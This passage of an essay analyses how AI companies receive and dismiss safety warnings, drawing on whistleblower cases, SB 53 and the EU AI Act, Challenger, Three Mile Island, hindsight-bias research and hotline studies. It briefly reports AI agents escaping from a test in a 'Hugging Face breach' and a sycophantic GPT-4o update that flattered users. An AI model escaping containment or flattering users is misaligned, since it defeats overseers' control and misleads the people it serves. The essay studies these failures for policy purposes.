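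*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger agreed with the warning in public while the company went on building more capable models, which is hard to explain as a failure to understand. Anthropic has long argued that careful companies should stay at the forefront because others will build the technology anyway, and someone who accepts that argument can agree with Coxon about the danger and still keep working.

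Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which is good evidence that he meant what he wrote but much weaker evidence that he was right, since people can make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer and Anthropic's main competitor, and a sceptic might see that as a financial motive. However, a post accusing the whole industry of recklessness would be unlikely to raise the value of those shares.

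Other people who resigned in 2026 also gave warnings, some more specific than others. In February, Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safety research team at Anthropic, wrote that the world was in peril and that he had often seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. The same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued that users had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and that advertising would give the company a reason to exploit those disclosures. OpenAI could have responded by publishing exactly which parts of a conversation could influence an advertisement and letting an outsider check. Sharma's warning was less specific, so it is much harder to think of a response that would have settled any of his concerns.

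Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. If he and Coxon are right, one company acting alone can make only limited progress, because it would fall behind a less careful competitor. But Anthropic could still make their prediction checkable by recording every oversight step it shortened or skipped before a release, with the reason, and showing the list to its board and to METR. A growing list would support Coxon's fear, while a short one would answer it better than a general assurance.

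### What it costs to speak

Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the 2024 letter, had left OpenAI that spring and refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk. After journalists reported on the agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them.

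Suppose someone in his position thinks a warning has a 5% chance of changing the company's behaviour (an invented figure). Risking $2 million on those odds is equivalent to paying $40 million for each change. Few people would do that, and those who would are probably unusually rich, worried or stubborn. Managers can therefore easily get the impression that only eccentrics are concerned, when the company's own contracts have kept everyone else quiet.

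The evidence that AI companies punish people for warnings is suggestive but disputed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, sent board members a memo in 2023 about the company's weak protection against foreign spies. He says OpenAI gave him a formal warning for the memo. The company dismissed him in April 2024, accused him of leaking information, and denied that his security concerns had led to the dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

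In both cases, the employee had criticised the company shortly before losing the job, and the company gave a different reason for the dismissal. The timing alone doesn't show which account is true, because a company with thousands of staff will sometimes dismiss a critic for a good reason, and a manager who wants to get rid of a critic can usually find a rule the critic has broken. Colleagues who can't tell which of these happened may decide it is safer to keep quiet.

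Research on other industries gives some idea of the risk. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Among the employees who had exposed a fraud and whose names were public, 82% alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. The sample leaves out people who raised a concern that their manager quietly fixed, so it probably overstates the danger of speaking to a manager. The finding is more relevant to someone like Jones, who signed a public letter.

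### Legal protection in December 2026

The law protects AI employees more than it did when Kokotajlo left OpenAI, but whether it would help a particular person depends on the details.

| Rules | Whom they protect | What a person may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate |
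| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | Any suspected breach of the law, including SB 53 | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to correct it |
| EU AI Act and Whistleblowing Directive | Employees, contractors and suppliers | A breach of the AI Act | The employer, a national authority or the EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public |
| Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not in force) | Employees, and in one version contractors | A breach of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Managers, federal officials or Congress |

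SB 53's protection for people who report catastrophic risks is narrow. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the danger must involve more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime committed by an AI system without meaningful human supervision, or a system evading control. Someone who expects a chatbot to contribute to hundreds of separate suicides would not qualify on that basis. By contrast, New York's general whistleblower law protects people who report a significant danger to even one person.

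The California law is also unclear about which employees it covers. Its definition could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, depending on how broadly it is read. It excludes outside evaluators and contractors, although AI companies often use contractors as red-teamers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes some of the narrowness to late amendments.

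Under the text of the law that FindLaw reproduces, an employee who does qualify has to show only that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This is a sensible way to handle mixed motives, because the company holds most of the documents that could show why it acted. She can also ask a judge to block the punishment while the case continues.

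The official penalty, however, is at most $10,000 for each violation. SB 53 defines a large developer as one with annual revenue over $500 million, and a company of that size takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. The threat of damages in a private lawsuit probably matters more. Protecting the employee also doesn't guarantee that anyone will deal with the danger. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to step in if the company has not broken a law.

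The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models, has an online tool for anonymous reports. Anyone with a professional connection to a model provider may use it, and the office can ask follow-up questions without learning who they are (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and, normally within three months, to report what it has done, a firmer commitment than Wardle got from OpenAI's bounty programme.

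Protection from retaliation for these reports was due to begin on 2 August 2026, though the legal reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu warned that some member states might be late in applying it. The directive also protects someone who goes public if an earlier report brought no proper action, or if the public is in imminent danger. California's rules have no equivalent. But AIWI, a group that advises AI whistleblowers, points out that the European protection covers only people whose contracts fall under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco can report to the AI Office, but the directive will not protect her if her employer dismisses her for it.

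In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the best chance of getting a vote, and they support it mainly because it covers substantial dangers that are not yet illegal and sets no minimum number of deaths. It would also stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration.

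Congress has been slow to pass any law on AI. By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In early December, members were still introducing and revising bills to regulate the most advanced models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

### Company policies, and whether the rules would have helped

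Companies can promise more than the law requires. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. Staff can go to a manager, the legal department or an anonymous hotline, and the company promises not to retaliate. In its safety policy of October 2024, Anthropic gave staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy and promised that no agreement would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, compared seven AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full.

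A published policy lets a former employee point to a promise the company broke. But the company writes the policy, investigates the complaints and can change the terms, so an employee who distrusts her managers has little reason to trust their hotline. Anonymity may not protect her. If only four people knew about a skipped test, the manager can narrow an anonymous report about it to those four, and may remember who objected at the meeting.

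Even the current rules would have given Jones little protection. Offensive pictures are not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so in California he would have needed good reason to believe that Microsoft was breaking a law, perhaps by misleading parents about the app's age rating. His letter to the Federal Trade Commission might then have been protected, but not his LinkedIn post or CNBC interview. Coxon had already resigned and wanted to address the public, so he mainly needed freedom from a contract that would have silenced him.

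The two OpenAI employees come closest to the people SB 53 was meant to protect. They wrote to executives, who count as proper recipients. To qualify for protection, they would have had to show either that they reasonably feared a disaster above the legal threshold, or that OpenAI was breaking the law, for example by failing to follow its own published safety framework. Sayidali and colleagues consider a similar case, in which an employee foresees the Hugging Face breach and tells the government. They conclude that it is unclear whether current law would protect her.

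Nothing public suggests that OpenAI punished either of them. The problem was that the executives could answer an email in a sentence and then forget it. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. If the two had been eligible to use that channel, the executives would have had to keep accounting for their answer, and directors who were not responsible for the release date would have seen it. Directors may still do nothing, and the employees who complained about OpenAI's security had also taken their concerns to the board.

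## Misreading, deliberate choice or hindsight

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how its board interpreted the employees' complaints about security. The directors may have misunderstood the danger, as Turner's account suggests, or understood it and decided that speed mattered more. They may have grown used to loose access because nothing had gone wrong. Or the complaints may look more important now than they could have looked then. Researchers have developed each possibility into a general explanation of disasters, and each explanation implies that a company's files should contain different evidence.

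### When small exceptions become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and engineers had found erosion on rings from earlier flights. In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan (2006) describes how NASA accepted one anomaly in the rings, then more and more, until flying with damaged rings was routine. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer argued that cold weather could make the rings fail. Managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died.

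NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam hit its wing during launch. Foam had struck the shuttle on every mission. "We were comfortable with it," the programme's manager said the day after the accident.

In Turner's account, people miss or misunderstand the discrepant events. NASA's engineers, by contrast, saw the erosion, measured it and wrote it down, but they came to accept more of it as each safe flight seemed to justify the next. Sheila Widnall, an aeronautics professor who helped investigate the Columbia accident, said that an organisation can move from having to prove a flight is safe to a position where "you have to prove that it's not safe to fly".

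A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The shuttle programme lost Challenger on its 25th flight. If each flight had carried a one in 25 chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

The Columbia investigators also examined technical problems that NASA had halted launches to fix during the same years. With the same budget and managers, NASA had accepted some anomalies but not others, so its culture in general can't explain the difference. Explaining it requires looking at how engineers classified each problem. They had classed damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles as a maintenance matter before the flights began.

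### Normalisation in AI companies

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are drifting in the same way. They take four mechanisms from earlier research on accidents:

- **Production pressure.** Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle, until the people who urge caution have to prove their case.
- **False assurance from prior success.** People treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
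- **Structural secrecy.** The ordinary division of labour keeps information from people who could act on it, even if nobody hides anything.
- **Erosion of independent oversight.** Regulators come to trust the companies they regulate and stop checking for themselves.

Challenger illustrates the first two. Barkett and colleagues illustrate structural secrecy with the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators there had improvised workarounds for minor faults for years, and nobody systematically reported or analysed them. When a valve stuck open, the operators did not understand the state of the reactor.

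The third case is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and 2019 because its software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Boeing had expanded the software's authority in steps and judged each one acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's managers overruled concerns from their own engineers.

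According to Barkett and colleagues, AI companies show all four mechanisms. They race one another, treat uneventful releases as a sign that their tests work, separate safety teams from product teams, and write and enforce their own safety policies.

The paper concedes that "consistency is not proof". Safety researchers' resignations and companies' policy changes would fit normalisation, but also organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. Engineers can inspect an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is an anomaly. AI companies also employ many people who study these risks, and are more aware of them than NASA and Boeing were of theirs at a comparable stage.

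The 737 MAX is an awkward example for the argument. Barkett and colleagues write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that the company's culture overrode their concerns under commercial pressure. That describes an overridden warning at least as well as a gradual change in what seemed normal. They also mention the Hugging Face breach, which shows that agents can escape from a test, but showing normalisation would require evidence that OpenAI's staff had become used to smaller escapes. The unexplained decision to let the test continue in June is consistent with this but doesn't establish it.

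Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell whether a company is learning or normalising risk. Researchers would code each revision of its safety policy as stricter or looser and compare the dates with outside events. Revisions that follow new safety information would suggest learning, while revisions that follow competitors' moves and become more permissive would suggest normalisation.

This is a good idea, but the two kinds of event often coincide. A competitor's new model adds pressure to move faster and also provides information about what such models do. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it could have been responding to either. Only a handful of companies publish such policies, and each has revised them only a few times, so one or two disputed classifications could reverse the result.

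### Deliberate choice

The simplest alternative to Turner's explanation is that managers understand the danger and accept it. Sociologists call the extreme version the "amoral calculator", a decision-maker who breaks a safety norm after calculating that the advantages outweigh the disadvantages. Perrow also emphasized power and interests more than culture, according to *Barry Turner*.

If this account is right, a company's files should contain both an accurate description of the danger and a reason for going ahead. Three AI cases fit best. OpenAI's executives answered the emails about monitoring by citing the release schedule, and managers released the flattering GPT-4o update knowing that testers had doubts. At X, safety staff had reportedly warned management repeatedly about Grok's images.

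All three leave out how large the decision-makers thought the danger was. Every release involves some risk, and accepting a small one is not amoral. If a manager releases a system believing the chance of serious harm is one in 1,000 when it is really one in ten, she has both misread the warning and overridden it. A record of her estimate would show this, but people who knowingly accept a serious danger have good reason not to write it down, so the lack of a record is only weak evidence that they didn't understand the danger.

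Changing the incentives is another way to test whether managers are choosing deliberately. If they are, a large new fine should change their decisions quickly, even if they learn nothing new about the danger. If they have misunderstood the danger or come to see it as normal, they will have no reason to connect the fine with what they are doing. OpenAI's postponement of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because the Hugging Face breach had changed both what OpenAI's executives knew and what they stood to lose.

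### Accidents that no warning could have prevented

Turner's explanation and the deliberate-choice explanation both depend on a usable warning having existed. Perrow argues in his theory of normal accidents that sometimes there was none. The theory applies to systems that are both complex, meaning their parts interact in ways people do not expect, and tightly coupled, meaning one failure leads to the next too fast for anyone to intervene.

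*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) explains the theory using Perrow's interpretation of Three Mile Island. Moisture from a blocked filter tripped some valves, backup valves were closed, a hanging tag hid the light that would have shown they were closed, and another indicator gave a false reading. Every plant has small faults like these, and none of them would have stood out beforehand.

Each such coincidence is very unlikely, but a great many are possible. As a made-up example, suppose a plant has 1,000 parts, and any given set of three has a one-in-a-billion chance each year of failing together and causing a disaster. There are about 166 million such sets, so the chance of a disaster in a given year is about 15%. If one happened, nobody could usefully have warned about the particular three parts that caused it.

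Downer adds what he calls epistemic accidents, in which engineers rely on a false belief that they had good reason to hold. In 1988 about 35 square metres of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, killing a flight attendant. Boeing had designed the skin so that a tear would stop after a short distance, and had pressurised a test section 150,000 times, twice the planned life of the aircraft, without producing a major crack.

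But the test section was new, dry and properly glued. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, had flawed bonding and had always flown short trips through salty air. Tiny cracks along a row of rivets joined into one long crack, which the design could not stop.

A critic could reply that there was a warning, since the industry already knew that some early 737s had flaws that led to cracking, and someone might have asked how much engineers could learn about an old fuselage in Hawaii from testing a new one in a laboratory. Downer answers that engineers can ask a question like this about every assumption they make, but cannot test them all. Before the accident, nothing indicated that this assumption was the one that mattered.

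The two theories differ on whether an accident is likely to recur. A normal accident is unlikely to happen again in the same form, and engineers learn little from it about valves or lights. An epistemic accident will probably recur until engineers correct the mistaken belief behind it, and is more likely with new technology. AI is very new, so Downer's theory should apply to it often.

The theory best fits the delusions that some ChatGPT users developed in early 2025, since the harm was unfamiliar and recurred in many people, but OpenAI had the emails and its own study by March. It doesn't fit the GPT-4o update well, because Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. In the Hugging Face breach, nobody could have been expected to know about the flaws in Artifactory, but OpenAI's staff had seen what the agents were doing.

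| Account | What the files should contain from before the harm | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Turner's incubation | A warning that recipients filed under a smaller or different problem | A note in which a recipient describes the danger correctly |
| Normalisation of deviance | Repeated reports of one anomaly, with looser limits after each harmless case | Full acceptance of the anomaly the first time it appeared |
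| Deliberate choice | An accurate description of the danger and a reason for accepting it | Decisions that stay the same when penalties rise |
| Normal accident | Many small faults with no obvious connection | One report that pointed to the harm |
| Epistemic accident | Sound tests and expert opinion in support of a false belief | Earlier evidence that the belief was false |

As at Hixon, a single case can involve more than one of these.

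### How knowing the outcome changes a warning

Anyone who reads such files after a disaster already knows the outcome. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports three experiments on how this knowledge affects people's judgement.

In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group learned nothing about the outcome. Four other groups each learned that a different outcome was the true one. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage. One set of students gave these average answers:

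| Outcome | Not told the outcome | Told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using four events, and the estimate rose in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed that the British had won thought it highly relevant that British officers had learned caution after some defeats, while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won thought it mattered much less. Investigators who know how an incident turned out could likewise give too much weight to one letter among the many on file.

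Trying to ignore the outcome barely helped. In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, and the rise was still 9.2 points. In the third, students had to guess the answers of others who did not know the outcome, and it was 8.7 points. Lawyers and journalists have much the same task when they ask what a manager should have realised.

Hindsight also affects memory. In a related study, people estimated the chances of events before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Afterwards, if they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. Interviews with former employees are therefore weaker evidence than dated emails, even if the employees are honest.

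Later researchers have disagreed about the size of the effect. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall correlation of 0.17. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of attempts to repeat the 1975 work, lists one success and two failures. The success had 890 participants and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians and a pooled effect of only 0.12 standard deviations. The other reports its result in almost the same words, so it may describe the same data.

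Even the hindsight effect Fischhoff originally found would not make a weak warning look overwhelming. On average, learning the outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it, so a user complaint with a 4% chance of being right would look in hindsight as if it had had about an 8% chance.

The effect can still change a verdict if a case is close. Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a city should have paid for bridge tenders over the winter, given the risk of a flood. Only 24% of those who did not know about any flood thought it should have, compared with 56.9% of those who knew that one had happened.

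Hindsight matters less when a warning was specific and written down at the time, because later events can't change its wording. The campaign groups' letter about Grok was such a warning. San Francisco's complaints about Cruise were much less specific, so readers who know about the accident should be wary of concluding that the complaints predicted it.

### What a sample of failures leaves out

Careful readers could correct for hindsight and still have the wrong sample, because inquiries cover only failures, as Perrow pointed out.

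Suppose that 1,000 companies operate for a year and ten have a disaster. Inquiries find that all ten had dismissed a warning. If 890 of the other companies had also dismissed one, the chance of disaster after a dismissed warning is ten in 900, or 1.1%, hardly more than the 1% for all companies. If only 90 of the others had, the chance is ten in 100, or 10%. The ten inquiry reports would be identical in both cases, but a dismissed warning would be a useful sign of danger only in the second.

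*Stakeholder safety communication*, a study of how patients and families tried to report risks, used accounts from a public inquiry into one unsafe hospital. Such accounts can show how staff turned people away, but not whether staff at safe hospitals did the same. Most of the AI cases share this defect, because they became public after something had gone wrong.

### Studies that compare many organisations

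A better design is to study organisations of all kinds and test whether their handling of reports correlates with later trouble. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports made through the internal hotlines of over 1,000 American public companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, which runs such systems.

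Stubben and Welch found that companies with more reports later had fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less. The reason may be that managers heard about problems in time to fix them. The opposite result was also plausible, because more reports might have meant that a company had more problems, and so more lawsuits later.

*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives effect sizes for an earlier version of the study, which covered over 900 companies. Companies with hotline use one standard deviation higher had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. There was no evidence of more reports to regulators.

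This does not prove that the hotlines prevented lawsuits. The companies that used them most were older, more profitable and, where Stubben and Welch could measure it, better governed. Such companies might face fewer lawsuits even without a hotline. The two researchers controlled for related differences, but nobody can fully measure how honest or competent managers are.

A count can also be low because the reporting channel doesn't work. Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, tested the hotlines of nearly 250 companies by making enquiries about alleged misconduct. One company in five had some obstacle, such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that didn't work.

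The results are weak evidence about outsiders, since employees made 92% of the reports whose senders gave their connection to the company. They are also weak evidence about dangerous products, because about 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and only 8% concerned workplace safety. Lawsuits are also an incomplete measure of harm, because a company can harm people who never sue.

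Reader and Gillespie (2020) come closer to Turner's question in *Stakeholders in safety* because they studied complaints from patients and their families. They asked 137 English hospital trusts, which each run one or more hospitals, for 50 complaints apiece, and 59 trusts sent a total of 2,017 usable complaints. Two trained coders identified the problems in each complaint and rated the severity of the clinical ones, such as a wrong diagnosis, from one to three. Reader and Gillespie then compared each trust's average severity rating with its death rate, the number of actual deaths divided by the number expected for its patients.

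The number of complaints was almost unrelated to deaths, with a rank correlation of 0.08, and so was the number of incidents that staff reported. But trusts whose complaints described more severe clinical problems tended to have higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.27. A model that included staff surveys and incident reports explained 3% of the variation in death rates, and adding the four measures based on patients' views raised that to 18%.

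A correlation of 0.27 is modest, and would arise by chance about 4% of the time if there were no link. Because Reader and Gillespie tried four patient measures, the probability that at least one would show a correlation this strong by chance was higher, perhaps 15%. The link was stronger in the full model, which makes chance a less likely explanation. More than half the trusts sent no usable complaints, and critics dispute how accurately the death measure reflects quality of care.

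A more serious problem with treating the complaints as warnings is that some may have come after the deaths. A hospital where more patients die has more bereaved families, and some will complain about the death itself. The study shows that complaints carry information about danger, but not that they came early enough to prevent harm.

A follow-up, *Online patient feedback as a safety valve* (Gillespie and Reader, 2022), used software to find likely safety incidents in patients' online comments. The resulting measure was also associated with death rates and was independent of what staff had reported. Patients often described incidents that staff had not noticed or resolved.

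### Why nobody can yet do this for AI companies

Nobody appears to have published comparable data on AI companies. The hospital results suggest that a study of them should measure the content of complaints as well as their number. Reader and Gillespie found their signal in an average of 34 complaints per trust, and an AI company could easily have someone read that many about each product.

The rest of the method is hard to copy. Statisticians can estimate how many patients a hospital should expect to lose, but there is no such baseline for how many of a chatbot's users should be expected to have mental health crises. There are also too few leading AI companies. A rank correlation of about 0.26 passes the usual test of significance with 59 trusts, but with six companies it would have to be about 0.89. A study would need to compare hundreds of releases or products instead, and only the companies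 have those records.

### A log that could decide between the accounts

A company could settle much of this by logging every serious warning about its products. Each entry would include the date and the sender's exact words. The recipient would write down what danger they thought the warning described, how likely they thought the harm was, what they decided to do, and why. Six months later, and again at two years, someone would update the entry with what had happened since, even if nothing had.

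The recipients' notes would help distinguish warnings that were misread from those that were understood but overridden. The probabilities they gave would show whether those who went ahead had judged the danger realistically. Normalisation would become visible over time, as staff accepted larger versions of the same anomaly without new evidence that it was safe.

The company could test whether the danger was visible at all by giving independent reviewers 40 old files with the outcomes removed and asking them to identify the half that came before a harmful incident. A reviewer who guessed at random would sort 27 or more correctly only about 2% of the time. If reviewers with the right expertise did no better than guessing, the warnings had probably become clear only in hindsight, as Perrow's and Downer's theories would predict. The reviewers would need to be unaware of the incidents, which rules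 out most of the company's staff and anyone who follows AI news.

When a company acts on a warning and no harm follows, the warning may have been false or the action may have worked. Anthropic never released the version of Claude Opus 4 that Apollo had warned about, so no one will find out what it would have done. The log should record whether engineers confirmed the fault, separately from whether the fault hurt anyone.

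Warnings that the company dismissed need a different check, since nobody will have looked for the faults they reported. The company could investigate a random sample of them. Suppose it dismisses 50,000 a year, investigates 300 and finds that six were right. That rate of 2% suggests that about 1,000 of the dismissed warnings were correct, although with so small a sample the true number could be from roughly 400 to 2,100.

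Companies have a legal reason not to keep such a log. Stubben and Welch note that managers may see even an ordinary hotline as a liability, because an opponent in a lawsuit could demand its records. A log in which executives estimate the chance of killing someone would be far worse for them in court. Barkett and colleagues recommend a system like the one American aviation uses, which collects anonymous reports and does not assign blame. An independent body could hold AI companies' logs on similar terms and publish the totals, but the law would have to protect the entries from use in court. That protection would also keep the entries from people harmed by the products.
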